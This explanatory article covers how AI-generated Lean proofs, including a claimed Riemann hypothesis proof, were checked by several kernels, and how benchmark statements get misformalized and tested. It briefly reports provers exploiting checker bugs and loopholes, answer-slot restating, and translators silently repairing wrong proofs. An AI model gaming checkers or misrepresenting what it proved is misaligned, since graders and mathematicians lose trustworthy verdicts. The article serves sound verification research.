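Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that members of a community project called rh-trim ran nanoda and two further kernels, Tenet (written in C#) and tenet-jvm (written in Java), and that all three accepted the whole proof.

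### Which checks were unfinished

According to ENTER.CO, the official kernel had accepted each module separately but had not finished checking the proof as a whole. This explains most of the apparent disagreement between unwire.hk, which reports that all modules passed a replay through the kernel, and iXBT.com, which reports that a replay of the full export was still running on 22 November.

In a module-by-module replay, the kernel checks each file's declarations and takes those of the imported files as given. Replaying every module covers every declaration, provided that each module's imports are the versions that passed. The replay also reads Lean's compiled files, which an attacker might have corrupted. A run on the full export starts with no declarations loaded and reads only inert data.

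Sutherland's two slowest checks were therefore unfinished when the communities certified the proof. The communities' joint statement lists the official kernel among the checkers used, so another participant may have completed a full run, or the statement may refer to the module-by-module replay. Either way, the certification did not depend on that run alone, because nanoda and con-leche had accepted the complete export in Sutherland's tests, and the manual allows a replay with an external checker instead of the official kernel.

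The accounts also conflict over which checkers have a formal proof of soundness. ENTER.CO names nanoda and con-leche, but Mint, which quotes the joint statement at greater length, names con-leche and con-ron. Mint is almost certainly right, because nanoda accepted a bogus proof in the summer of 2026.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. This is close to the truth, but the checkers give somewhat less protection than the same number of independent ones would. con-leche and con-ron appear to share a design, lean4lean derives from the official kernel, and Tenet and tenet-jvm are probably related, judging by their names. That leaves about four separate designs, two of which had the same bug a few months earlier.

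Understanding AI's conclusion also leaves out the comparison of statements. If both comparison tools had missed a difference, the kernels could all have worked correctly and still accepted a proof of the wrong theorem. A fault in the export program would matter less. The kernels check whatever the export contains, so as long as the comparison tools read the same export, an export error should lead to a rejection or a mismatch.

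The proof is very likely valid, because an undetected exploit would have to get past four kernel designs and two comparisons with a definition that other people wrote. Models found exploits against single kernels in the summer, and once against two, but nothing on this scale.

### Checks on the shortened editions

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter editions that they had made with Claude. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines of code and the compact one about 76,000. Both prove the same five theorems.

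The compact edition's main benefit for checking is that it needs less time and a smaller machine. ITHome reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a large rented machine. The compact edition takes one to two hours on a computer with 12 processor cores and 24 GB of memory, if the user already has a compiled copy of Mathlib. Many university offices have such a computer, so a sceptical mathematician can check the proof without relying on anyone else's report. The compact edition is still far too slow for verify_proof's 15-minute limit and, with 792 files, does not fit its format.

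Anthropic's team ran the first checks on its own work. The new editions contain no `sorry` and use only the three standard axioms. The team replayed every module through Lean's kernel and ran Comparator, nanoda, con-leche and con-ron, all of which accepted the result. Comparator was version 4.35.0. If that number follows Lean's, as it appears to, its kernel included the summer's repairs.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that outside checks by Rubinstein and Sutherland had favourable results. Rubinstein announced on 26 November that he had finished checking the compact edition without finding an error. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by 1 December people had raised some points of terminology and technique but had not substantiated any serious error. They had also used computers to confirm some of the theorem's concrete consequences for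 prime numbers.

The shortening is some further evidence against a hidden exploit. Gopinathan could reduce Kumar's Collatz "disproof" to a short proof of `False` because a single contradiction makes everything else in a file unnecessary. Sernau's team had good reason to remove unnecessary code, and a contradiction somewhere in Alpöge's library would have let them remove nearly all of it, but they still needed 76,000 lines. The evidence would be stronger if they had searched for a contradiction directly, but it is hard to see why a proof that relied on one would stop shrinking at that length.

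## When the formal statement is not the intended problem

For the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could compare the proof with a definition that other people had published a year earlier. Most formal statements get far less scrutiny. Benchmark developers translate hundreds or thousands of problems, often with a model's help, and an error can stay in the files for years. The checker then gives full marks to a valid proof of the wrong statement, and no prover can succeed on a statement that is false by mistake.

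### Contradictory hypotheses

If a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, nothing satisfies them and any conclusion follows. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. One example comes from FormalMath, a collection of 5,560 Lean problems that Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited. The original problem concerns a sequence in which, for every positive integer n, the terms a_d for all the divisors d of n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n divides aₙ. The Lean version reads:

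```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n
```

Here `∀ n` includes 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so for n = 0 the sum is 0, while 2⁰ is 1. The hypothesis `ha` therefore implies 0 = 1, and a solver can finish the proof without any number theory.

The same trouble with zero occurred in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems. An early version expressed "N is the smallest period of this infinite word" as "no number below N is a period". Shifting any word by 0 steps leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and the hypothesis can never hold. The audit reproduces a model's proof that derives a contradiction from this hypothesis without doing any combinatorics.

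### Missing conditions and misplaced quantifiers

Another CombiBench problem is to show that, given 997 points in a plane, colouring the midpoint of every pair red produces at least 1,991 red points. The first Lean version did not require the points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement was false. It also counted each point as the midpoint of itself and itself, which could have produced as many as 997 extra red points. The current version fixes both errors.

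Formalizers also drop parts of the task. A 1983 IMO problem asks for a proof of an inequality about the sides of a triangle and asks when equality holds. Several versions of miniF2F keep only the inequality.

A missing condition is sometimes harmless. One of the audit's main examples is a linear algebra exercise from ProofNet, a set of 371 undergraduate problems. Given a linear map T on a finite-dimensional vector space V, the solver has to find a subspace U that T maps onto its whole range and that meets T's null space only at 0. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", but the result is a more general theorem that is still true. Any complement of the null space will do as U, and by the axiom of choice, which Lean accepts, every subspace of every vector space has a complement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, despite their expertise in finding faulty statements, mistakenly call the missing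 condition essential.

The order of quantifiers matters too. "For every n there is a prime larger than n" is Euclid's theorem. "There is a prime larger than every n" is false, although its formal version contains the same symbols in a different order.

### Operations that always return a value

Mathematicians leave 1/0 undefined, but a Lean function has to return a value for every input, so Lean and Mathlib use default values. Division by zero gives 0, and so does the square root of a negative number. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. The identity a − b + b = a therefore fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 0 + 3 = 3.

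A FormalMath problem shows how far this can change a statement. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The solver has to prove that M is a proper subset of N. The Lean version uses natural numbers throughout:

| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 as intended | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in the Lean version | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

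M contains 2, since 1² + 1 = 2, but Lean's version of N does not. The formal statement is therefore false, and the inclusion holds in the opposite direction.

Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers. One problem asks for the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. In the Lean version, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the smallest n is 9 and the intended answer cannot be proved.

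### A wrong definition behind a familiar line

A Lean statement can look just like its textbook version but mean something different because of how its notation is defined. One calculus problem in the audit asks for an indefinite integral, which is a family of functions that differ by a constant C. The formal version has the shape `∫ x, f x = ... + C`, but in Mathlib this notation means the definite integral over the whole real line, which is a single number. Because C can be any number, the formal statement sets one number equal to infinitely many different ones. A reader who knows calculus but not Mathlib would probably approve it.

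### The answer slot

A solver can also answer a question by restating it, as in Comparator's Riemann hypothesis example, on benchmark problems that begin with "find" or "determine". One such problem, from the 2007 Putnam, is to find the number of pairs of real polynomials P and Q such that P² + Q² = X²ⁿ + 1 and P has the higher degree. The answer is 2ⁿ⁺¹.

A benchmark can write this answer into the statement, as in the version that DeepSeek's small model attempted. The solver then has to verify a formula instead of finding one, which is often much easier. The benchmark can instead leave a slot for a function of n, but a solver can fill it with "the function that returns the number of such pairs", which makes both sides of the equation the same expression. Google DeepMind's formal version of Erdős problem 123, a yes-or-no question, leaves a similar slot.

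Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, addressed the dilemma by releasing two corrected editions of miniF2F. The simplified edition, v2s, gives the answer in both the informal and the formal statement, while the competition edition, v2c, removes it. For multiple-choice problems, v2c includes the options in the formal statement, so the solver has to choose one and can't just restate the problem as the answer.

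No such list exists for most olympiad problems, and a simple rule such as "the answer must be a number written in digits" fails too. A 1981 IMO problem defines a function f by recursion and asks for f(4, 1981). The value is a tower of 1,984 twos, minus 3, which is too large to write out in digits. The miniF2F version avoids this difficulty by asking only for a proof of the rule that leads from f(4, y) to f(4, y + 1), so a solver can earn full marks without finding f(4, 1981).

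### How many benchmark statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 released versions of five benchmarks. They report 4,833 findings, of which 398 are certified, meaning that the tool produced formal evidence of a fault. Most of the others are warnings, for instance about a division whose divisor might be zero. The main versions compare as follows:

| Benchmark version | Problems | All findings | Certified faults |
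|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, Lean 4 port of 2023 | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, same port today | 488 | 135 | 6 |
| miniF2F-v2s | 488 | 181 | 8 |
| miniF2F-v2c | 488 | 193 | 8 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |

Dividing 4,833 by the number of problems would not give an error rate, because the versions overlap, one statement can trigger several warnings, and some warnings are harmless. The auditors labelled a sample of 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 42 were real problems. In the miniF2F port, findings rose from 79 to 135 while certified faults fell by more than half, so the raw count is also a poor guide to the number of faults.

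Half of the certified faults are axioms declared in ProverBench, DeepSeek's own set of problems. These axioms do not show that the problems are false. FormalMath's 141 certified faults give a better idea of how often a statement is provably broken. They affect at most about 2.5% of its problems.

Human readers find many more errors than a search for contradictions and counterexamples does. Ospanov and colleagues compared all 488 miniF2F problems with their informal versions and corrected more than 300 of the Lean statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable, and many others were too easy because the formalizer had simplified the goal, added a helpful assumption or restricted the variables, for example to non-negative numbers. The easier statements are still valid theorems, so such a search will not find them.

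Ospanov and colleagues say every theorem in their corrected editions is provable, but the later audit reports three counterexamples in each. These claims can't both be true of the same files, so either the released files differ from those described in the paper or one of the two teams made a mistake.

The audit did not cover PutnamBench. The problem is likely to continue in new benchmarks that use model-written statements. When Herald, an autoformalization model, translated the miniF2F test set, an automatic judge approved 97.5% of the translations, but human experts judged 62.7% of them correct.

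### What corrections do to scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults, corrected them by hand and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions. After the corrections, DeepSeek's small model solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two. The sample is tiny, but it shows that impossible problems lower a score because they still count toward the total. The auditors found the opposite effect on ProofNet, where repairing statements that were too weak reduced pass rates.

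Ospanov and colleagues measured both effects in a setting that resembles an olympiad. A model translated each informal problem into Lean, human experts selected a translation that matched the benchmark's text, and a prover attempted it. The researchers then compared the resulting theorem with the original problem. With Kimina's translator and the strongest of their provers, a small Goedel-Prover-V2 model, the test-set results were:

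| | Original miniF2F | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of problems with a proof that Lean accepted | 77.5% | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| The same, without excessively simplified problems | 49.2% | 69.7% | 61.5% |

On the original benchmark, more than a third of the accepted proofs were for much easier problems than intended. Experts had already compared the translations with the benchmark's informal text, so most of the errors responsible were probably in that text. The paper's abstract gives lower figures for the original benchmark, 36% in one sentence and 40% in another, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

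The first row fell only from 77.5% to 74.2% between the original and v2s, although the team had changed hundreds of statements. In the original, impossible problems lowered the score and simplified ones raised it, so the two effects partly cancelled. A plausible overall score is therefore weak evidence that the individual statements are right. Comparisons between papers are even less reliable, because at least half a dozen versions of miniF2F are in use and, according to the audit, authors often do not specify which one they used.

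### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The theorem applies to any list of bases d, each at least 2, whose fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. For such a list, every natural number is a sum of one term per base, where each term uses only the digits 0 and 1 in its own base. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For example, 14 = 10 + 4 + 0, and these terms are 101 in base 3, 10 in base 4 and 0 in base 7.

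The proof is short. A number with only the digits 0 and 1 in base d is a sum of distinct powers of d, so the task is to write every natural number as a sum of these powers across all the bases.

1. List all these powers in increasing order, with a separate entry for each base. The list starts with the 1s.
2. Let s be the next entry. For each base d, the powers already listed add up to (D − 1)/(d − 1), where D is the next power of d and is at least s.
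3. Add these totals over all bases. Because the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1, the result is at least s − 1.
4. Each entry is therefore at most 1 more than the sum of all earlier entries. By a known result, Brown's criterion, every natural number is then a sum of distinct entries.

Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li had asked a harder question in 1996. In Google DeepMind's formal version, the bases are distinct, are at least 3 and have no common factor. The question is whether, for any k ≥ 1, all sufficiently large numbers are still sums of this kind when the term for base d must also be divisible by dᵏ. With k = 1 and the bases 3, 4 and 7, the 1s are excluded, so 1, 2, 5 and 6 cannot be written as such sums. The short proof fails at the start because the list no longer begins with 1.

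According to Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran Aristotle, said the Lean statement was faithful to a strengthening of the conjecture on the Erdős problems website. Terence Tao explained in a comment quoted on Hacker News that Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them. Ammanamanchi and colleagues go further and call the Lean version a misformalization that Aristotle exploited.

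Thomas Bloom, who runs the website, had already disagreed with that description. In the Lean Zulip thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), he confirmed that the proof correctly settles a question Erdős asked in two problem collections from 1997, but added that it appears to have no bearing on the 1996 version. Bloom's account is more accurate. The Lean statement matches what Erdős published in 1997, so any mistake was in Erdős's text, not in its translation into Lean. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant to ask the harder question and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it.

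Bloom said the solved version was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously in 30 years. A scoreboard that listed Erdős problem 124 only as "solved" would mislead readers into thinking that both published versions had been solved.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians have asked whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution. Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description, which has four alternatives, and a proof of any one of them counts:

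| Alternative | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every suitable smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth forever |
| B | Repeating box | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | Smooth force allowed | For some start and force, no smooth flow with bounded energy lasts forever |
| D | Repeating box | Smooth force allowed | For some start and force, no smooth flow lasts forever |

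On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of alternatives C and D by an internal system, together with a Lean formalization. The written version of the theorem starts with a fluid at rest, with any positive viscosity. A smooth force acts on it within a bounded region and for a limited time. The flow stays smooth until time 1 and its energy remains bounded, but its maximum speed becomes unbounded as time approaches 1. OpenAI concludes that no smooth flow with bounded energy and the same initial state and force can last forever, which is C. Because the motion stays inside a bounded region, the construction also fits into a repeating box, which gives D.

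The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* questioned whether this answers the prize problem. It called the force "the crux" and took OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company doubted its own case. The objection about the force is serious. Alternative A concerns fluids without an outside force, so A and C could both be true, and OpenAI's theorem leaves open whether a fluid can break down without one. The problem remains unsolved for anyone who understood it as that question.

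The opposing case rests on the official text, which explicitly allows a smooth force. Smoothness is a demanding condition, and earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had achieved breakdowns only with forces that were not smooth enough for the prize problem. OpenAI's force stays finite and smooth even at time 1, so the infinite speeds do not come from an infinitely strong push. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The inference from the unclaimed prize is also weak, because OpenAI states without qualification in its announcement that the result resolves the problem.

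The doubts about the force seem to come mainly from commentators. The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct, but they objected that they could learn little from it and criticized how the companies had behaved. OpenAI's reading of the Clay text is much stronger than the commentators'.

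Whether the Lean theorem expresses C and D correctly is a separate question. OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* repository describes two theorems that match these alternatives and explains how to check them with Comparator. Someone still has to compare the challenge file and the definitions it uses with Fefferman's text.

Small details in the definition of a "solution" can change the problem. In January 2026, Tomas Skrivan wrote on the Lean community's chat that an older formal statement of the problem was wrong, partly because its solutions had a finite end time, whereas the Clay problem is about flows that last forever. Mathlib defines a divergent integral as 0, so a careless bound on the energy would admit flows with infinite energy. That would make A easier to prove, because more flows would count as solutions, and C harder, because the prover would have to rule out more of them. A definition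 that is too strict would have the opposite effect, making C too easy.

Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* offers a separate formal statement of all four alternatives. It handles such details carefully. For example, it uses a one-sided time derivative at time zero, because an ordinary derivative there would depend on the flow at negative times. A Lean proof that OpenAI's theorem implies this version of C would be useful evidence, since two companies are less likely to have made the same mistake translating Fefferman's text.

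## Testing a formal statement before it is used for grading

Graders can catch many of these mistakes before scoring begins. They cannot prove that a formal statement matches the original problem, because the problem is written in ordinary language and a proof only relates formal statements to each other. Translating the problem a second time for comparison might introduce a new mistake. Most tests therefore look for errors. If the original theorem is true, a counterexample to the formal statement shows that the translation is wrong, but the translation may still be wrong when a search finds no counterexample.

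People have to judge what remains, and they don't always agree. For *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026), three experts independently scored translations of 59 university-level statements. Pairs of experts agreed on 76% to 91% of the cases. In one case, they disagreed about a Lean statement that a certain function is one-to-one. The statement left out that the function respects multiplication, because the function's type in Lean already guarantees this. Two experts rejected the translation and one accepted it.

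### Expert review

In an expert review, someone who knows both Lean and the mathematics compares the challenge file with the original problem. She checks the hypotheses, the range of each variable and the order of the quantifiers, reads every definition the statement uses, and then accepts or rejects the statement.

Checking a formal statement takes more work when it depends on more definitions. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Jason Rute called for challenge files that import only Mathlib, so that everyone has the same target. Joseph Myers pointed out that Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures relied on more than 4,000 lines of additional definitions, which a reviewer would have to read or trust. Timothy Chow thought a lemma in an ordinary preprint was a harder case than a famous conjecture, because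 an average referee can hardly tell whether the Lean theorem matches the one in the paper.

Experts also miss errors. Zhang and colleagues rechecked translations that a majority of their reviewers had called faithful, and used Lean to confirm two errors. One was a missing condition, a ≤ b, without which the statement was false.

A review can also go out of date when someone edits a definition that the statement uses. *ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated reviews of 12,898 theorems across 229 pairs of consecutive Mathlib revisions. In 118 cases, the compiled statement or a definition behind it had changed enough to need another review. Comparing only the text of the statements would have missed 78 of these cases. Benchmark developers who update Mathlib should therefore compare compiled statements and definitions, as Comparator does for submissions.

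### Trying to break the statement

Several tests need only the formal statement:

- **Prove the negation.** A prover tries to show that the statement is false. If the original theorem is true, success means that the translation is wrong.
- **Derive a contradiction.** The tester replaces the conclusion with `False` and tries to prove the result from the hypotheses. Success means that the theorem is vacuous.
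- **Try small instances.** A program substitutes small or random values and computes both sides. This test would have exposed the sets M and N in the previous section, where 2 belongs to one but not the other.
- **Drop a hypothesis.** The tester removes one condition and checks whether the theorem still holds. A condition that makes no difference may be harmless, or may be a sign that the formalizer wrote it wrongly.

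Che and colleagues' tool ProofPatch runs all four. For example, when it dropped the hypothesis m ≤ n from the subtraction identity n − m + m = n, random testing found the counterexample n = 0, m = 1, which shows that the hypothesis is necessary.

The team ran these tests on 1,527 statements, mostly model-written translations of textbook exercises, that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful. The tool found a counterexample or contradictory hypotheses in 47 statements, and people had labelled all but two of these unfaithful. Both exceptions are false for n = 0, so their labels seem to be wrong. If a removable hypothesis also counts as a warning, the tool flagged 85 statements, ten of which were labelled faithful.

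Alarms from such a tool are thus very reliable, but it found only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of those it missed were true and consistent but did not express the original problem, which nobody can detect without reading that problem. Random testing is also of little use for statements about infinite sets or real numbers, which a program cannot simply enumerate.

An unexpectedly easy proof is also a sign that the formal statement may be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that AI work on the Erdős problems exposed errors in two formal statements: problem 56 was missing a hypothesis, and problem 480 had a condition that excluded zero for the wrong variable.

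### Proving known consequences

A sanity lemma is a fact that must hold if a definition is right. For example, a correct definition of "smallest period" should let a formalizer prove that the word 010101… has smallest period 2. The flawed CombiBench definition fails this test because it counts 0 as a period. Each lemma tests only the cases it covers, so a useful set includes examples that should satisfy the definition and examples that should not.

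*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into an automatic score. Each of its 178 advanced problems has hidden theorems, called shadows, which follow from the intended statement and together imply it. For the 1983 IMO problem, one shadow could be the inequality and another the condition for equality. A candidate statement must imply every shadow, so a version that omits the equality case fails. The shadows together must also imply the candidate, which catches unwanted extra claims.

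The strongest system tested produced Lean code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but passed this test on only 11.2%. The test agreed with experts on 98.8% of outputs from six systems, compared with 80.6% for BEq+, an equivalence checker. Rejecting every output would have done about as well as BEq+, because accepting whatever compiled agreed with the experts on only 17.8% of the outputs, which implies that about 82% compiled but were unfaithful.

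The shadows come from a reference formalization, so any mistake in the reference carries over to them. Han and colleagues withdrew one topology problem after finding such a mistake. A language model drafts the shadows, and experts repair them where necessary. This takes about ten minutes per problem on average, and the benchmark can then test any number of translations.

### Proving two formalizations equivalent

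If two people formalize a problem independently and a Lean proof shows that their statements imply each other, it is unlikely that only one of them made a mistake, but both may have made the same one. Benchmark developers usually compare a new formalization with a trusted reference instead.

The strictest comparison checks whether the two statements are definitionally equal. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) tested this comparison on translations that four Lean experts had judged. The comparison recognized 36% of the correct translations of miniF2F problems and 6% of those from ProofNet. Other methods, including the one in *ASSESS* (2025), compare the statements' syntax trees and return a similarity score, but the score doesn't prove whether the statements mean the same thing.

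Accepting any proof of equivalence is too lenient, because unrelated theorems can then count as equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". Mathlib contains proofs of both, so a prover can show that each implies the other by ignoring the assumption and proving the conclusion directly. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs of unrelated theorems.

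BEq, a method from 2025, limits the prover to certain tactics and requires the proof of each statement to mention the other. This requirement is weak because a proof can mention a statement without needing it. BEq's successor, BEq+, replaces the language model with fixed search strategies. According to *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024), BEq+ recognizes 48.3% of the correct translations in ProofNetVerif, a set of labelled translations, compared with 30.9% for a simpler search.

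Li and colleagues' method, SemantEq, instead specifies which steps may turn one statement into the other, such as rearranging the logic, changing variables or rewriting with an equation from the library. It then inspects the proof term to see whether the starting statement did any work. They compared it with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif, using the published labels and their own revised ones:

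| Labels | Method | Equivalent pairs accepted | False accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | SemantEq | 242 of 471 (51.4%) | 0 |
| Published | BEq+ | 230 of 471 (48.8%) | 8 |
| Revised | SemantEq | 242 of 369 (65.6%) | 0 |
| Revised | BEq+ | 228 of 369 (61.8%) | 10 |

Both methods reject many good translations. The published labels allow a fairer comparison than the revised ones, which favour SemantEq. The revision changed 102 labels from equivalent to non-equivalent, and the team looked at 88 of those pairs because its own programs had not accepted them. People made the final decisions, but they did not search as hard for mistakes in the pairs that SemantEq had accepted.

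The same problem affects the paper's results on equivalence proofs written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Under two of the four prompts, the model proved both directions for 43 to 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. SemantEq's audit of the proofs accepted none of the 104 and 81.1% of the equivalent pairs. The model's results clearly show that a compiling proof of equivalence is not enough to establish that a pair is equivalent. The audit's result on the 104 pairs is less informative, since most of them were in the set because the audit had not accepted them.

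### Back-translation and model judges

Back-translation lets people who can't read Lean take part in the review. One model translates the Lean statement into ordinary language, and then a person or a second model compares the result with the original informal statement. The first model must be given only the Lean statement, because it might otherwise repeat the original instead of translating the Lean.

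The original text that a formal statement is compared with also has to come from a real source. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* (2026) audited the ReasBook collection and found that for 1,834 of 1,864 entries, the ordinary-language text was a gloss generated by the formalization system. Comparing the Lean with these glosses mainly tests whether the system's outputs are consistent with each other.

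A model can also judge the Lean statement directly. Zhang and colleagues accept a translation if it compiles and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro give it at least 9 points out of 10. They compared this rule with LeanScorer, another model judge, on the 59 statements that their experts had scored:

| | Two judges | LeanScorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the expert majority | 54 of 59 | 45 of 59 |
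| False accepts | 2 of 46 accepted | 3 of 39 accepted |
| False rejects | 3 of 13 rejected | 11 of 20 rejected |

Other tests gave less encouraging results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to check 92 problems for six types of error. It found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Che and colleagues used Qwen3.5-122B as a judge, and it was right about 84.5% of their labelled statements. On graduate-level statements, it reported 78 faults, of which 40 were real. Giving it the results of the automatic tests did not help, because it already detected most of the faults they had found.

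Researchers can also overestimate a judge's accuracy by tuning it on the data they use to test it. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) discloses that its team finalized the judge's prompt after measuring the judge's agreement with annotators.

A judge also becomes less useful as the translations improve. Suppose it wrongly rejects 10% of faithful translations and wrongly accepts 10% of unfaithful ones. If 30% of the translations are unfaithful, 79% of its rejections are correct, but that falls to 8% if only 1% of the translations are unfaithful.

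Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern when GPT-5.2 judged translations by the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations that compiled, but a review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol classed only four of them as translation errors. Claude had written some of the translations under review, and in an earlier trial the review had missed about one error in six. Still, GPT-5.2 certainly made some mistakes, because it graded the two translations differently in nine pairs that Lean proved equivalent.

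These errors matter more when the judge supplies a training reward. Li and colleagues point out that a model rewarded for unfaithful translations learns to produce them. The provers in earlier sections learned to exploit loopholes in their checkers in the same way.

### A false statement that reads correctly

One of Zhang and colleagues' problems says that a non-empty set G of real n × n matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. A Lean statement with the hypotheses and conclusion of the translation they tested is:

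```lean
theorem contains_identity (n : ℕ)
    (G : Set (Matrix (Fin n) (Fin n) ℝ)) (hne : G.Nonempty)
    (hmul : ∀ A B, A ∈ G → B ∈ G → A * B ∈ G)
    (hinv : ∀ A, A ∈ G → A⁻¹ ∈ G) :
    1 ∈ G
```

A natural back-translation would be: "Let G be a non-empty set of real n × n matrices. If G contains the product of any two of its members and the inverse of each member, then G contains the identity." This matches the original, and a mathematician would see why it is true. For any A in G, its inverse is also in G, and so is their product, which is the identity.

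The Lean statement is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible square matrix as the zero matrix. Testing the smallest interesting case, n = 1, exposes the error. The matrices are real numbers in this case, and the set G = {0} satisfies every hypothesis, because 0·0 = 0 and Lean's inverse of 0 is 0. But G does not contain 1. The same example proves the negation of the theorem.

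Trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses would not have revealed the error, because the set of all invertible matrices satisfies them. Random testing would probably have missed it too, since it can't easily generate sets of real matrices. Someone has to think of the zero matrix, or a prover has to find it while trying to prove the negation. Adding the hypothesis that every matrix in G is invertible fixes the statement.

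Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 gave this translation 6 points out of 10 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it 10. The human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2, so one of them also missed the error.

### Grading proofs written in ordinary language

Students and most AI models write proofs in ordinary language. To grade such a proof with Lean, a model has to translate both the problem and the solution into Lean, and the verdict applies only to the translations.

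Letting the model correct its translation until it compiles does not solve this. When Zhang and colleagues gave a GPT-5.2 agent access to Lean's error messages, the share of problem statements that compiled rose by an average of 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that failed the researchers' two-judge test.

Even a faithful problem statement is not enough to grade a proof. Suppose a student derives b from a, and then c from b, but both steps are wrong. If c follows from a by another route, a strong prover may find that route and Lean will accept the result, even though the student's proof deserves little credit.

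Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how often models make such repairs. They made 2,637 small edits to problems and proofs from miniF2F and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Some edits changed a number or a symbol, and others deleted the reason for a step. For example, a correct proof might go from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and an edit might change the 14 to 16. A faithful translation keeps the 16, so Lean rejects the step. If a model restores the 14, Lean accepts the translation even though the edited proof is wrong.

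All seven models often restored the original content, and they rarely followed edits inside miniF2F proofs. Four were built to find proofs, so it is not surprising that they repaired errors, but the two designed to translate proofs did so too. The edits were artificial and another model classified most of the results, so the study does not show how often a grader would repair a real student's error. It does show that a passing verdict can't be taken as evidence about the original proof unless someone checks the translation step by step.

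Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, use Lean more cautiously, to help find the first wrong step:

1. A model splits the proof into small steps and records the known facts and the current goal at each one.
2. It rates how suspicious each step looks and selects the earliest suspicious one, along with a few steps before it.
3. It writes down what each selected step has to establish and translates this claim into Lean.
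4. A model judge scores the translation from 0 to 1. The score is √(P·C)·H, where P measures how well the translation keeps the premises, C how well it keeps the conclusion, and H its overall fidelity.
5. The system counts Lean's verdict as evidence only if the translation is faithful enough, and then names the first wrong step or declares the proof correct.

Multiplying the scores prevents a perfect conclusion from making up for missing premises. If P is 0.25 and C and H are both 1, the score is 0.5.

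With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, the system correctly judged 81.4% of 350 olympiad-level proofs, compared with 72.3% when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from using Lean and how much came from examining the proof in smaller pieces. The system still misjudges nearly one in five olympiad proofs, and because a model scores the translations, it also has the weaknesses of model judges.

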